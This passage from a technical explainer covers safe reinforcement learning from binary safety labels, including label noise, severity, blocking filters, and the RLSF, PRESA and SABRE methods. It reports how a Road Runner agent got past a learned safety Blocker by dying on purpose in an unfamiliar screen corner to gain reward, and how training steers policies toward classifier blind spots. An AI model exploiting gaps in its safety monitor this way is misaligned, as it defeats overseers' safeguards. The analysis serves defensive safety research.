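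Wrong labels are also a problem, because in plain binary search a single one permanently eliminates the true limit. At the 14 per cent error rate estimated from the button-pressing study, seven labels in a row are all correct only about 35 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, asking each question five times and taking the majority raises this to about 86 per cent, but requires 35 labels. People probably make more errors near the limit, where an efficient learner asks most of its questions. Dasgupta describes this kind of noise as challenging because the labels inside the region of disagreement become less reliable as the region shrinks.

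Choosing questions also helps when a limit depends on many quantities at once. In *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014) study an unknown list of $n$ numbers, only $s$ of them nonzero. In a safety problem, these could be the weights in a safety score. Each yes-or-no answer shows which side of a plane the list lies on. If the planes are fixed in advance, later ones are increasingly unlikely to cut through the region where the list could still lie, and the error can't fall faster than about $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the number of answers divided by $s\log(n/s)$. If the learner shifts each plane based on earlier answers, the error can fall exponentially in $\lambda$. For a robot, shifting the plane would mean finding a situation slightly more or less dangerous than the last one, which is harder than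 changing a number in a circuit.

### Labels only for actions taken

Bennett and colleagues let the agent ask about actions it never took. Without that permission, safe learning from exact labels stalls.

Suppose the car has a known safe speed of 0.2, the limit could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and the car gets a label only for the speed at which it drives. If it drives only at speeds known to be safe, it stays at or below 0.2, where the label is always "safe", so it learns nothing more. If it takes chances and happens never to exceed the limit, each faster drive raises the lower end of the range, but the upper end stays at 1 because only an "unsafe" label can bring it down. Either way, the car never locates the limit. Numeric readings don't have this problem, because they change as the car approaches the limit from the safe side.

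Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, restrict labels to actions the agent has taken. They note that if the safety function has no regularity, nobody can infer the safety of an untried action. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore assumes that the labels come from an underlying score and that similar situations have similar scores. It also treats the labels as noisy, which helps.

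### Recovering a score from noisy labels

LoBiSaRL's model gives each state-action pair a hidden score $g(s,a)$, a weighted sum of known features such as speed and distance. The higher the score, the more likely a "safe" label. The usual choice of curve is the logistic function:

$$\Pr(\text{label is safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g(s,a)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g(s,a)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a "safe" label. A pair that gets "safe" half the time has a score of 0. A pair that gets it 88 per cent of the time has a score of $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2.0.

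The formula works only because labels for the same speed vary. If labellers never erred, they would label speeds of 0.10 and 0.49 "safe" every time, and the labels could not be used to tell the two speeds apart. In *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) found the same effect when reconstructing a table of hidden numbers from yes-or-no entries. Without noise, very different tables can produce the same yes-or-no entries, even when every entry is known. With suitable noise, researchers can recover the numbers, in some conditions as accurately as if they had seen them directly.

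The car can therefore learn something about the limit while driving safely. Suppose "safe" labels make up 88 per cent of the total at speed 0.1 and 73 per cent at speed 0.2. The scores are 2 and 1, and a straight line through them reaches zero at 0.3. With 100 independent labels at each speed, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, whereas two exact readings of the score would have given the limit without error. If the score curves, the estimate can be badly wrong however many labels go into it. Wachi and colleagues use a cautious lower bound on the score rather than the estimate itself, and that bound must stay above the score at which a pair counts as sufficiently safe.

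A score of 2 also depends on the labeller, not only on how safe the car's behaviour is. If, in the earlier model of labelling errors, a person's momentary slips follow a logistic distribution and she makes no other errors, the hidden score is the pair's distance inside the boundary divided by the size of her typical slip. For a labeller whose slips are half as large, the same pair would have a score of 4, and she would call it safe 98 per cent of the time, even though the car's behaviour is identical.

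The 12 per cent of "unsafe" labels could come from mistakes or from a stricter minority of labellers. If the labellers judge finished recordings, the labels could also be correct, because the action ends badly in 12 runs out of 100. LoBiSaRL's guarantee treats the probability of a "safe" label as the probability that the action is safe, which fits this last case much better than the other two.

None of these explanations involves how bad the result would be. If twelve per cent of labellers objected to overtaking before a bend, and twelve per cent objected to brushing a kerb while parking, both actions would get a score of 2.0. Leaving a plainly visible scratch on a parked car could get a far worse score than either, because every labeller would object to it.

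The same distinction matters in filters for language models. *Safety settings*, Google's documentation for its Gemini models, explains that the filter blocks text according to the probability that it is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. For example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might consider the second sentence more severe.

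### A scratch and a fatal crash

The constraint also ignores severity, because a 0/1 cost only counts unsafe steps and gives a scratch the same weight as a fatal crash. Suppose one driving policy scratches a parked car on two trips out of 100 and does nothing worse, while another only causes harm on one trip out of 100, when it kills someone. If each event takes up a single step, their average costs per trip are 0.02 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.015 rejects the policy that scratches cars and accepts the one that kills. No threshold can accept only the first policy, because the second has a lower cost.

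When the requirement is that no unsafe action ever occurs, any unsafe action rules a policy out, however minor. Yes-or-no labels therefore fit this requirement much better than they fit a limit on average cost. Severity still matters when the safety classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier is trained only to make few errors, labelling a collision with a kerb as safe counts the same as labelling a collision with a pedestrian as safe.

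### Asking for more than one yes or no

One remedy is to ask several yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether it could damage property, injure someone or kill someone. Each question has its own cost and threshold, so the designer must decide how much of each harm is tolerable, but not how many scratches equal a death. Text filters already work this way. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and severe toxicity. Google lets developers set a threshold for each of several harm categories, so the maker of a video game can permit more dangerous content in its dialogue. Google always blocks certain core harms, however, such as content that endangers children. In a CMDP, these core harms would have a threshold of zero that the developer can't change.

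The labeller has to answer more questions, and the most important ones will almost always get the same answer. If one pair in 1,000 were unsafe and one unsafe pair in 100 could kill, 10,000 randomly chosen pairs would contain about ten unsafe ones and most likely no lethal one. The designer would have to seek out or stage lethal situations in a simulator.

Another option is to grade actions as harmless, minor, serious or fatal. The labeller then has to judge severity as well as safety, and if she labels an action before it happens, she also has to imagine how it might end. She may then give a likely scratch and an unlikely death the same middling grade. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* avoids this by scoring each harm category separately for probability and severity. A person could also judge the two separately, but this would double her work.

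Finer scales don't guarantee better predictions. Davenport and colleagues reduced film ratings from 1 to 5 to a single bit each, and their method predicted significantly better from the bits than a standard method did from the full ratings. This shows that a learning method can fail to use the extra detail, but the comparison changed the method as well as the data, so it doesn't prove that people should use coarser scales. Davenport and colleagues also point out that a five-point scale cuts off its ends, since a film rated 5 might deserve a 6 or a 7. Similarly, a safety scale that stops at "serious" would give a broken leg and a death the same grade.

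Turning grades into one cost would again force the designer to decide how many scratches are as bad as a death. The designer can avoid this by converting each grade into nested yes-or-no labels (at least minor, at least serious, fatal) and capping the rate of each separately. A cap of 0.05 for minor harm and 0.00001 for fatal harm would admit the policy that scratches cars and reject the one that kills. But the designer would need about 300,000 independent trips without a death to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that the true rate is below the stricter cap of one in 100,000.

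## How does a learned safety classifier constrain a policy?

Once people have supplied enough labels, a designer can train a safety classifier, which estimates the probability $\hat p(s,a)$ that a state-action pair is safe. The designer can use this estimate to check each action just before the agent takes it and replace any that look unsafe, or to penalize the policy for such actions during training. A recent method, PRESA, trains the policy directly on the labels, without a classifier.

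### Blocking an action and substituting another

The check runs at every step. The policy proposes an action $a$, and the classifier estimates the probability that it is safe in the current state. If the estimate reaches a cutoff $\tau$, the agent carries out the action. If not, a filter searches for the nearest action that passes:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{a'}\|a'-a\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat p(s,a')\ge\tau .$$

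Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner near the stairs proposes to move at 0.5 metres a second, but the classifier accepts only speeds of 0.2 or less. The filter then substitutes the closest safe speed, 0.2. This rule works for speeds and steering angles, but a set of buttons has no obvious measure of distance, so the designer needs another way to choose the substitute. The designer also needs a default, such as stopping, for states in which the classifier accepts no action. Many designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter replaces an action, so that the policy learns to stop proposing such actions.

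Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran an early test of blocking on three Atari games. One of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. Each decision gave a yes-or-no label for a state-action pair. The researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on these labels, and it replaced the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

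Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to decide which events would count as catastrophes. They chose ones that an action could still prevent at the last moment.

| Game | Catastrophe | Substitute for a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without "Fire" | No catastrophes |
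| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

None of these substitutes was the nearest permitted action as the formula defines it. In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty and kept choosing until the Blocker allowed an action, and the Blocker always left at least one available. Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders is a strong result.

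The results were worse in Road Runner, partly because the agent could score more by causing the catastrophe. If it died at the right moment, it could replay part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After about 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

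Mistakes in the labels also contributed to the deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about one death every 10,000 frames.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in an episode, yet catastrophes continued at a low rate. To find out why, the researchers counted how often an agent still attempted catastrophic actions when those actions were blocked. It attempted 0.012 per episode while it was learning, 0.003 after they froze its learning, and none after they also removed the randomness from its choices. Removing only the randomness did not help. The researchers concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were because it so rarely experienced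 one. A policy that seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes may therefore still need the filter.

They estimated the human labour by multiplying three numbers: the seconds per label, the number of observations for each catastrophe observed, and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. For Pong this gives

$$0.8\times 166\times 120\approx 16{,}000\text{ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.}$$

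Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the middle number rose to around 100,000. With an agent this careful, labelling would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that a human would have to watch for at least a year, and they concluded that their implementation would not scale.

Later researchers changed what happens after the classifier blocks an action. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a policy trained on human demonstrations takes control when a classifier detects an unsafe state. The same paper says that Saunders and colleagues trained agents without a single catastrophe, which is true for Pong and Space Invaders but not for Road Runner.

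In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent also hands over to a policy known to be safe, but it does so when an estimated total cost exceeds a budget, not when a single action is judged unsafe. The total is the cost so far plus a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, every training episode is safe. The method requires a safe policy from the start and a cost for each step. If that cost came from a safety classifier, the guarantee would be only as reliable as the classifier.

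### Charging a cost of 1

The alternative is to turn the classifier's estimate into a cost. In RLSF, Chirra and colleagues charge 1 when a pair is more likely unsafe than safe:

$$\hat c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat p(s,a)<\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This cost fits the CMDP formula, so many existing constrained algorithms can use it. Chirra and colleagues chose PPO-Lagrangian, one of the algorithms in the benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. It combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training method that makes small changes to the policy, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. If $J_r(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total reward, $J_{\hat c}(\pi)$ its expected total predicted cost, and $\xi$ the cost threshold, the problem becomes

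$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_{\hat c}(\pi)-\xi\big).$$

Training alternates between the policy and the price. The agent first runs its current policy for some episodes, and the classifier assigns a cost to every step. The algorithm then estimates each action's reward advantage $A^r$, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state, and its cost advantage $A^c$. A common form of the PPO update is

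$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_\theta A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_\theta,1-\kappa,1+\kappa)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad A=\frac{A^r-\lambda A^c}{1+\lambda}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\rho_\theta$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip removes any benefit from pushing that ratio more than $\kappa$ (often 0.2) away from 1. Finally, the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

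$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_{\hat c}-\xi)\big),$$

where $\hat J_{\hat c}$ is the average predicted cost in the latest episodes.

Suppose the threshold is one unsafe step per run, the step size is 0.05, and the robot averages three unsafe steps. The penalty for each unsafe step then rises by 0.1 per round, so after 20 such rounds it has gone from 0 to 2 units of reward. The robot keeps breaking the limit until the penalty is high enough to stop it. If the average then falls to 0.5, the penalty drops by 0.025 per round. With a threshold of zero, the penalty can never fall, because the average number of unsafe steps is never negative.

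*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this kind of alternating scheme with a new algorithm that stays inside the constraint throughout training. Both learn from yes-or-no feedback, and both were tested on a small artificial problem and a language-model task. The alternating scheme came closer to the best achievable reward but repeatedly crossed the constraint boundary during training. The new algorithm never crossed it, but halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term of its theoretical bound on human queries by 256.

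Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF with scripted labels. On HalfCheetah, where the constraint limits the runner's speed, RLSF broke it on 0.06 per cent of steps, compared with 0.42 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. On Point Circle, which limits the agent's position, RLSF did worse than PPO-Lagrangian (1.9 per cent against 0.4). The PPO-Lagrangian figures come from its best run, whereas the RLSF figures are averages over six runs. Four harder tasks allowed some cost. RLSF met the threshold on three of them and narrowly missed it on the fourth, with a cost of 41.25 against a limit of 40. PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost missed the same one. Evidently, a learned 0/1 cost can largely replace the true cost in simulation when the labels are correct.

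A designer could also constrain something other than a sum of step costs, as TraCeS does with the acceptability of a trajectory.

### Training the policy directly on the labels

Gong and colleagues object that errors in a learned reward and a learned cost build up over long tasks, and that the constrained algorithm adds more errors. Their method, PRESA (Preference and Safety Alignment), learns neither a reward nor a cost. It uses pairs of recorded segments, and for each pair a person picks the segment that does the task better and labels each segment safe or unsafe. The agent doesn't act in the environment during training.

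PRESA begins with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ trained to imitate all the recordings. It scores a segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy is than the reference policy to choose the recorded actions. The segment's utility is this score minus the average score $z_{\text{ref}}$ of all segments:

$$u(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-z_{\text{ref}} .$$

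The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the utility. Small changes in the probability of each action add up quickly over a segment. Suppose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1 and the average score is 0. If the new policy is 5 per cent more likely than the reference to take each of the 64 actions in a segment, the utility is $64\ln 1.05$, or about 3.1.

The safety loss pushes the utility of safe segments up and that of unsafe segments down:

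$$L_{\text{safety}}=w_s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(u(\sigma))\big]+w_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(-u(\sigma))\big],$$

where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The weights $w_s$ and $w_u$ keep the more common label from dominating. They matter a great deal: on four tasks, removing them raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72 times the limit.

Gong and colleagues then read the sigmoid as a probability. With a label $y$ of $+1$ for safe and $-1$ for unsafe, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(y\,u(\sigma))$ is the probability that the policy, used as a classifier, assigns to the correct label. This lets them turn the loss into a constraint:

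$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^{+}\succ\sigma^{-})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sigmoid}(y\,u(\sigma))\big]\ge\delta .$$

The objective rewards agreement with the person's preferences. $P_\pi(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)$ is the sigmoid of the difference between the two segments' scores, with a different constant in place of $\beta$. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint as before, so the constraint's weight grows while the average is below $\delta$.

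Gong and colleagues define an acceptable policy as one that reaches $\delta$ on every segment, but the formula they optimise is weaker and requires only the average to reach it. With $\delta$ at 0.9, a policy that scores 0.95 on 95 segments and 0.1 on the other five passes, even if the robot falls down the stairs in those five. A $\delta$ of 0.95 also does not mean that the agent will act safely 95 per cent of the time, because $\delta$ measures how well the policy separates recorded segments.

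### How well PRESA works

Gong and colleagues published PRESA as a three-page extended abstract at the AAMAS 2026 conference, and the full version covers 38 simulated tasks. A script labelled a segment as safe if its true cost stayed within a proportional share of the whole trajectory's budget, so a "safe" segment could still contain unsafe steps.

The table shows the number of tasks, counted from the full results, on which each method's average cost was within the limit. BC-Safe imitates only recordings that meet the true cost budget. Safe-RLHF, adapted here to control tasks, learns separate reward and cost models from feedback.

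| Task suite | Tasks | PRESA | BC-Safe (true costs) | Safe-RLHF | PRESA's average cost (limit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 21 | 15 | 17 | 8 | 1.23 |
| BulletGym | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.81 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.51 |
| All | 38 | 31 | 31 | 12 | |

PRESA therefore did much better than the method that learned separate models, and matched simple imitation of recordings already known to be safe, which is a good result for a method that isn't given the true costs. But it exceeded the cost limit on seven tasks, and on one of them its cost was almost six times the limit, so the results don't support the abstract's claim that PRESA consistently satisfies the constraints. The main results table in the full version lists ten of the 21 SafetyGym tasks, and the average cost on those ten is 0.78. The average over all 21 is above the limit, mostly because of two running tasks.

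PRESA learned from 10,000 pairs of segments, or 20,000 safety labels. On BulletGym, 2,000 pairs gave an average cost of 0.84, nearly the same as with all 10,000. The average cost rose to 1.09 with 500 pairs and 2.01 with 100.

When Gong and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the safety labels at random, PRESA stayed within the limit on all four tasks. At 20 per cent it broke the limit on one task, and at 30 per cent on two. The slip rate estimated from the button-pressing study, about 14 per cent, is in the range that PRESA mostly tolerated, but human errors are unlikely to be spread as evenly as random flips.

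They also ran an experiment with human labels on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People judged the finished policies from ten trajectories for each of three training runs per task, without knowing which method had produced each policy.

| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe on the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PRESA | 87% | 83% |
| Preferences only, reflecting both task and safety | 80% | 73% |
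| Safe-RLHF | 70% | 55% |

With 30 trajectories per task, the gap between 87 and 80 per cent is two trajectories, so PRESA's advantage over preferences alone could easily be chance. Its advantage over Safe-RLHF is less likely to be chance, although there were only three training runs. About one in seven PRESA trajectories was still unsafe, which would be far too many for a real car.

### How false-safe errors accumulate

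A filter lets an unsafe action through when the policy proposes one and the classifier mistakes it for safe. Suppose that 5 per cent of the actions a policy attempts are unsafe, and that the classifier passes 2 per cent of those. The violation rate is

$$0.05\times 0.02=0.001\text{ per step}.$$

If the errors are independent, about 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs will then contain at least one violation.

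A classifier that catches 98 per cent of unsafe actions thus fails to protect most runs. To fail in only 5 per cent of runs, it would have to let through no more than about one unsafe action in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, a designer would have to test the classifier on about 3,000 independent unsafe examples and find no mistakes, whereas Saunders and colleagues had 120 labelled catastrophes for Pong.

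In practice the share may be lower, because errors tend to cluster. If the classifier can't recognise one particular cord, the robot may cross it many times in one run and never come across it in another.

The policy can help by attempting fewer unsafe actions. In Pong, the trained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames. A filter that missed 2 per cent of those attempts would allow about one violation every five million frames.

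### Moving the cutoff

A stricter cutoff reduces false-safe errors but blocks more safe actions. To see how quickly the number of blocked safe actions rises, suppose the classifier's raw scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for unsafe actions and one for safe ones, with centres four standard deviations apart. As before, 5 per cent of attempted actions are unsafe.

| Unsafe actions passed | Safe actions blocked | Chance of a violation in 1,000 steps |
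|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 39% | 0.5% |

How much reward the agent loses depends on which safe actions the filter blocks. A robot that has to pass a chair at 0.3 metres a second instead of 0.4 loses almost no reward, but if the filter stops it from going through a doorway, it can't earn any reward in the room beyond.

With the 0/1 cost, safe actions wrongly flagged as unsafe use up the cost budget. In the table's first row, a robot that did nothing unsafe for 1,000 steps would still receive a predicted cost of about 26. If the threshold were 10, the algorithm would make the robot avoid some safe actions until the predicted cost fell to 10.

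A designer who can say how much worse one error is than the other can calculate the cutoff. Suppose passing an unsafe action does $K$ times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Blocking is better when $(1-p)K>p$, where $p$ is the probability that the action is safe, so the cutoff should be

$$\tau=\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

RLSF's cutoff of one half on the probability that an action is safe treats accepting an unsafe action and rejecting a safe one as equally bad. If accepting an unsafe action is 99 times as bad, the cutoff should be 0.99. This calculation requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, and the designer again has to assign a numerical value to harm.

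Saunders and colleagues set their cutoff by trial. They suggest starting with one that blocks nearly everything and relaxing it until the agent can learn the task. PRESA has no cutoff for single actions, but raising $\delta$ makes it stricter in a similar way. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit, while the normalised reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. On a task with a rolling ball, the same change reduced the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 times the limit, but the reward fell by almost half, from 0.35 to 0.19. Most of that drop in reward had occurred by $\delta = 0.65$, when the cost was already well within the limit.

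*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a cutoff with a statistical guarantee to select recorded trajectories for a policy to imitate, not to block actions. A model trained on comparisons of short clips scores every trajectory. A script then labels a random sample of 200 as within or over the cost budget. The procedure starts with a cutoff that selects the highest-scoring 15 per cent of trajectories, and lowers it for as long as a test on the labelled sample indicates that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe. If even the strictest cutoff fails the test, the procedure certifies nothing. The chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe is at most 10 per cent.

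With the limit at a quarter unsafe, the procedure certified a cutoff on only four of 15 tasks. When Haroon and Fleming tightened the limit to 5 per cent, it certified none. Two hundred yes-or-no labels take little effort to collect, but they are not enough to guarantee a limit that strict.

### Why test accuracy overstates the protection

Designers usually test a classifier on labelled examples held out from the training data. Those examples come from earlier policies, but the classifier has to constrain the policy that training produces next. During training, the agent is more likely to find a classifier error if it can earn more reward from it.

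Suppose a house has 200 unsafe shortcuts that would each save the robot time, and the classifier recognises 98 per cent of them, missing four. If the robot tries these shortcuts at random, the classifier lets through 2 per cent of its attempts, which matches the error rate on the test examples. But training penalises the robot for the 196 shortcuts that the classifier blocks and rewards it for the four that get through. Eventually the robot attempts only those four, so the classifier stops none of its unsafe actions, even though its accuracy on the test examples is still 98 per cent.

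The Road Runner agent found such an error when it moved to the corner of the screen. Penalizing steps instead of blocking them doesn't remove the problem. The agent receives no penalty for an unsafe step that the classifier labels safe, and a rising penalty multiplier increases the incentive to switch to such steps.

The Pong Blocker blocked every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even when Saunders and colleagues tested it on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering. The zone was a simple strip at the bottom of the screen, and the agent had no way of entering it that was unfamiliar to the classifier. A classifier is more likely to fail when there are many kinds of hazard and the labels cover only some of them.

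PRESA has no classifier to exploit, but a policy trained on recordings can still reach states that are missing from them. Gong and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled segments, a policy's safety score on the data comes close to its expected score on new segments from the same source. The proof doesn't support their conclusion that a policy which scores well will, with high confidence, remain safe in use, because the segments then come from the new policy instead of the source of the recordings.

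Haroon and Fleming measured this gap. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected recordings were unsafe, below the limit of 25 per cent, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Policies that imitated only safe recordings still went over budget on three of 20 tasks. In a related analysis that used a learned safety score to weight individual steps, the score's accuracy on held-out data didn't predict whether the resulting policy would be safe.

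### Relabelling, ensembles and pessimistic estimates

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels as the policy changes. RLSF alternates between running the policy, asking for labels, and retraining the classifier and policy. To reduce labelling, Chirra and colleagues ask only about trajectories that contain enough new states. They give each state a short code that similar states usually share, and count a state as new if its code hasn't appeared among the labelled data. In their comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries on average, and its agents learned better than agents trained with other ways of choosing what to label, which had a budget of 2,000 queries. The number of queries falls automatically as the policy stabilizes.

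This rule would probably have flagged the Road Runner agent's corner. It wouldn't catch an error in a familiar state, because nobody would look there again. The agent may also have already done something unsafe by the time a person relabels it. SABRE avoids this by using only policies that it can certify as safe from the labels so far.

Another remedy is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a warning. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this remedy to robots that plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. A classifier trained on yes-or-no failure labels classifies the predicted states. In one example, a simulated car drives into a danger zone that is missing from the training data. The world model wrongly predicts that the car jumps to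 a safe place, and the classifier correctly classifies the predicted place as safe.

Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would therefore not help, so Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and count a transition as a failure if the networks disagree too much. Their measure of disagreement distinguishes a lack of knowledge from randomness. If a wheel sometimes slips, for example, all the networks can learn the same spread of outcomes, so the randomness alone doesn't make the transition count as a failure. When the filter rejects an action, a fallback policy steers the robot away from known failures and uncertain predictions. The researchers report that this worked in simulation and on a real robot arm, including while a person used the arm to play Jenga.

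The method sets the limit on disagreement using data the model had not trained on, so that the filter accepts a chosen share of familiar transitions. This limits needless interventions, but the method does not guarantee how many hazards the filter will catch in unfamiliar transitions, since nobody has examples of every unforeseen situation.

An ensemble can also make the cost estimate itself pessimistic. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four networks to estimate the future cost of an action, and its filter uses the highest estimate, so an underestimate by one network isn't enough to let an unsafe action through. If each network independently missed 2 per cent of unsafe actions, all four would miss fewer than one in a million of them. But networks that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and all four would miss the cord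 under the rug. The paper presents the method as a heuristic and doesn't prove that the highest estimate is high enough.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) builds the caution into training on recorded data. The method raises the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar state-action pairs, lowers their estimated reward, and then applies a Lagrangian constraint. The policy therefore chooses an unfamiliar action only if it looks better than a familiar one. This protects against errors that make actions look safer or more rewarding than they are, but it also keeps the agent away from safe actions missing from the recorded data, which only new labels can recover.

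A designer can also label what the finished policy does, which avoids the shift because the examples come from the policy being checked. Haroon and Fleming did this by labelling each episode for whether it exceeded the cost budget. Across the 15 tasks, they estimated the chance of exceeding the budget at 22.4 per cent for policies trained on their selected recordings and 62.7 per cent for policies that imitated all the recordings. This test needs no assumptions about the classifier, but the policy has to run first, and it has to be tested again after any further training.

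## Can an agent learn the boundary without ever taking an unsafe action?

Every safety classifier makes some false-safe errors, which often go unnoticed until the agent has acted on them. Bennett and colleagues designed SABRE (short for "safe binary-feedback reinforcement learning") to rule out such errors from the first episode. SABRE allows an action only if every candidate safety function that fits the labels so far classifies it as safe. They prove that an agent using SABRE takes no unsafe action during training and very probably ends up close to the best safe policy. The proof relies on assumptions that often fail with real labellers and in real houses.

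### What the agent has at the start

An episode lasts $H$ steps. At each step, the agent picks one of $A$ actions and earns a reward between 0 and 1. As before, between episodes it can ask the error-free labelling oracle about any action in any state it has visited. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate safety functions, which must contain the true function $f^{\star}$.

The agent also starts with a policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ that is known to be safe in every state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this policy could be to stay put. For other machines, Bennett and colleagues suggest ending the episode early or handing control to an expert.

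Finally, SABRE needs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which it uses as a black box. Given any reward function and any set of permitted policies, this algorithm must, with high probability, find a policy nearly as good as the best one in the set. It must also follow only permitted policies while it learns.

After the agent has collected a set $\mathcal{D}$ of labels, the permitted policies are

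$$\Pi(\mathcal{D})=\{\pi_{\text{safe}}\}\cup\{\pi : f(s,\pi(s))=+1 \text{ for every state } s \text{ and every } f\in\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})\},$$

where $\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})$ is the version space, the candidates that fit all the labels. The proof of safety takes one line. The true function always fits the labels, so it is one of the functions in $\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})$, and any policy that all of them classify as safe really is safe. This holds with certainty, whereas most guarantees in the field hold only with high probability.

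The agent can check every candidate quickly, even when there are infinitely many, if the safety score is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance. For each new pair, it uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest scores that any weights consistent with the labels could produce. The pair is certainly safe if the lowest score is zero or more, and certainly unsafe if the highest is below zero. Otherwise, the agent needs a label.

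With a linear score, if the owner labels two pairs of speed and distance safe, every pair on the line between them is safe too. Suppose the owner says the robot can safely move at 0.2 metres a second when it is one metre from the stairs, and at 0.4 when it is three metres away. Then 0.3 at two metres must also be safe, because a linear score that isn't negative at either end can't be negative halfway.

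A designer can keep the black-box algorithm within the permitted set by using the kind of filter described earlier and replacing any uncertified action with one from $\pi_{\text{safe}}$.

### How much reward the missing knowledge costs

A robot that never moves is safe, but it doesn't clean anything. The cost of caution depends on how often a safe policy would reach a state where the surviving candidates still disagree about some action. I will call this an unsettled state. Let $U(\mathcal{D})$ be the highest probability, among all truly safe policies, of reaching at least one unsettled state in an episode. Lemma 1 of the paper states that for any permitted policy $\hat\pi$,

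$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi_{\text{safe}})\;\le\;\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi;\Pi(\mathcal{D}))+H\,U(\mathcal{D}).$$

Here $\mathrm{SubOpt}$ is how far a policy's expected total reward falls below that of the best policy in the set after the semicolon, and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of all truly safe policies, whether or not they have been certified from the labels.

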